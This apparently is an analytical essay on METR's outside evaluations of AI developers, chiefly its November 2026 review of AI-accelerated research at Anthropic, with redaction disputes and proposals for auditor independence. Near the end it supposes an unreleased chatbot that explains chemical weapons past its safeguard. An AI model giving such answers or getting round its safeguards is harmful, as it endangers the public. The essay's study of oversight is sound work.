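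The table compares the terms of METR's main engagements. "Not stated" means that the published accounts used here do not settle the point.

| Engagement | Access | Fee to METR | Company veto | Company's right to redact | METR's right to disclose redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations, from 2023 | Mostly tests of models from outside | None | Yes, over certain reports | Not stated | Not stated |
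| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts | None | Not stated | Anthropic redacted its own report | Not stated |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning, a questionnaire | None | No, but a silent exit | Any non-public information about the company | Yes |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Six days on site, no questions to the model | None | Not stated | Non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms | Yes |
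| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | Three weeks of testing by two people | None | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | None | Not over the main conclusions | Any non-public information | Yes |

### The acceleration review of November 5, 2026

In its most thorough review so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In a process called recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version even faster, so dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff.

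thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw. The data included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of how much researchers spent on AI agents, and internal analyses of unsettled questions. Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive and ruled some topics out of the interviews. Two of its researchers collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR would have struggled to interpret the data without them, but it also meant that the company helped shape the evidence about itself.

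METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On an index Anthropic uses to combine the results of many tests, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

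METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also saw no evidence of major obstacles that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident because its view had changed several times as more information arrived.

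Anthropic let METR publish a good deal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the version METR published disclosed three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and roughly when Anthropic finished training each. It also included informal polls in which staff using the newest model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

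The full report was about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles. According to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, the cuts limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

METR's redaction statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, was unusually blunt. METR wrote that it had been free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal for questions of this importance. The statement included a table of the key evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told METR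 to remove.

### McCandlish's defense and the reader's problem

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the executive responsible for its safety policy, responded on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He described this as a tradeoff that he thought Anthropic had got right, though he said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

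This is a better case for secrecy than OpenAI made for its GPT-4 report in 2023. McCandlish said who would benefit from the details and what they could do with them, and an outside organization had read the withheld pages. Anthropic also published the general warning while withholding the method, much as the American biosecurity board first proposed for the bird flu papers. But Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to withhold details, so outsiders cannot tell which led to any particular cut.

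Anthropic also removed the information about what is driving the speedup, which is the part of the conclusion that most needs checking. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate, and better models could keep pushing it up. If AI accounts for only 20 percent, other causes would have raised it to about 1.8 times, and there would be much less reason to fear a runaway process. The published test scores would look the same in both cases, so readers cannot use them to tell which is true.

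The public version kept the staff polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. A reader who did not know about the missing pages might think METR had relied on the polls. METR did apply a consistent standard. In May it had discounted a staff survey that Anthropic used to show low risk, and in November it discounted polls that suggested very fast progress.

METR's judgment is harder to trust because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR said that much of it allowed several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to fit it together. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Another group of experts could have read the same 100 pages and come to a different conclusion. Letting at least one more organization read the full report under the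 same confidentiality terms would therefore be worthwhile, and it would not give rivals a roadmap.

thezvi endorses a stronger version of this idea, first suggested by the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then obtain the evidence without the company's consent. They might not keep it confidential, however, and a company that expected subpoenas would have a reason to invite fewer evaluators. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were the price of getting the report at all.

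The trade-off may well have been worthwhile, because METR could publish conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. METR reported that the company had sped up, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. In a separate review released that day, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would provide an analysis in the following weeks, including an assessment of where it stood against that policy.

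It is less clear whether the findings hurt Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Some investors would be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. So the review shows that METR could contradict the company's public account, but not what would have happened to a finding that frightened investors.

### Funding and access

METR is funded by donations, not by the AI companies, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An evaluator with that much money can afford to lose a client, but it still cannot buy access to an unreleased model.

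A reader commented on METR's May post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably right at the time, but the balance has shifted somewhat because Amodei and Altman have since publicly promised to admit evaluators, and a company that expelled METR now would have to explain why. It could still quietly choose another evaluator next time, or invite METR only when it expected favorable findings. Charnock and colleagues warn of such selective invitations when reviews take place at the developer's discretion.

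Companies have good reasons to be careful about which evaluators they admit. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its internet-facing systems. METR disclosed both incidents and believes nobody reached sensitive information, but a developer deciding whether to share its training data would reasonably want to know about them.

### Proposed terms

Several proposals from 2026 would give evaluators firmer rights. A useful test of each is whether an evaluator that wants to be invited back could still publish a finding that embarrasses the company.

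Amodei's September essay would let a developer redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. The developer could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavorable. But the rule would apparently have allowed McCandlish's cuts in November, since he described the details he withheld as commercially sensitive. That category is so broad that someone other than the company needs to decide what falls within it.

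The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. As Charnock and colleagues summarize these, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess or payments that depend on the result. These are good rules for an evaluator that charges fees. But METR takes no fees for this work and still admitted to holding back, so rules about money don't address its main source of dependence.

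Charnock and colleagues go further and want evaluators to be present continuously, have the same access as employees who do similar work, and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Each report would state the evidence, the limits of the review, whether any redactions affected the conclusions, and which earlier recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company would publish a response, including its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. Serious concerns would go to a named senior employee and then to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government.

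The fixed schedule is the most useful part, because if a report is due in March and none appears, journalists can ask why. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings but still require disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. This would be better than no disclosure, but they recognize that it could reduce a report to a bare statement that a review took place, and they want developers to guarantee that they will not block publication.

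Evaluators who work continuously on site may come to share the views of the people they assess. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' off-site colleagues check the findings from time to time. They also propose cooling-off periods before an evaluator can take a job with the developer or a competitor, though these could make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts.

Outside evaluators of AI companies still lack the legal backing that inspectors have in some other industries. American law does not let a slaughterhouse process animals for human food without a federal inspector present, so one that expelled its inspector would have to stop work. The nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant. An AI developer that ended a voluntary assessment could keep training models without interruption.

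In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Publishing an audit's level would help readers avoid mistaking a few days of interviews for a thorough inspection. But an auditor can reach a high level only if the company grants the necessary access, so auditors would still depend on the company even if the scale made that dependence visible.

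Once yearly audits begin in Illinois in 2027, large developers will no longer be able to avoid outside review altogether, but they will still choose their auditors, who may hope to be hired again. Auditors would be more independent if a public body picked them, or if companies had to keep the same auditor for several years and could not dismiss it over a bad report.

### Arrangements since September 2026

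The October work at OpenAI was the first embedded assessment METR published after Amodei and Altman made their promises. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as employees, which would rule out much of the control that OpenAI kept over the four outside assessors it named in November. McCandlish said that the acceleration review at Anthropic began before Amodei promised a permanent team of embedded evaluators and was separate from that team.

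If the invited evaluator discovered that an unreleased chatbot explains chemical weapons, METR's earliest terms might have allowed the company to stop her report. Under the November terms, she could publish her overall conclusion about the risk, while the company could remove the chatbot's answers and the wording that defeats the safeguard. That division suits this finding well. But if the company treated the failure itself as non-public information, it could also remove any mention of it, and she could say only that something important was missing.

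The model might also go on sale before her report was ready. None of METR's published terms described above would delay a launch, and a quarterly report could reach customers up to three months after she found the flaw, so she would need a way to reach the board quickly. Her position would be weakest if her contract covered only hacking and she found the weapons answer by accident, because the company could then call the finding out of scope as well as confidential. California's whistleblower law does not clearly protect outside evaluators who report such a finding anyway.
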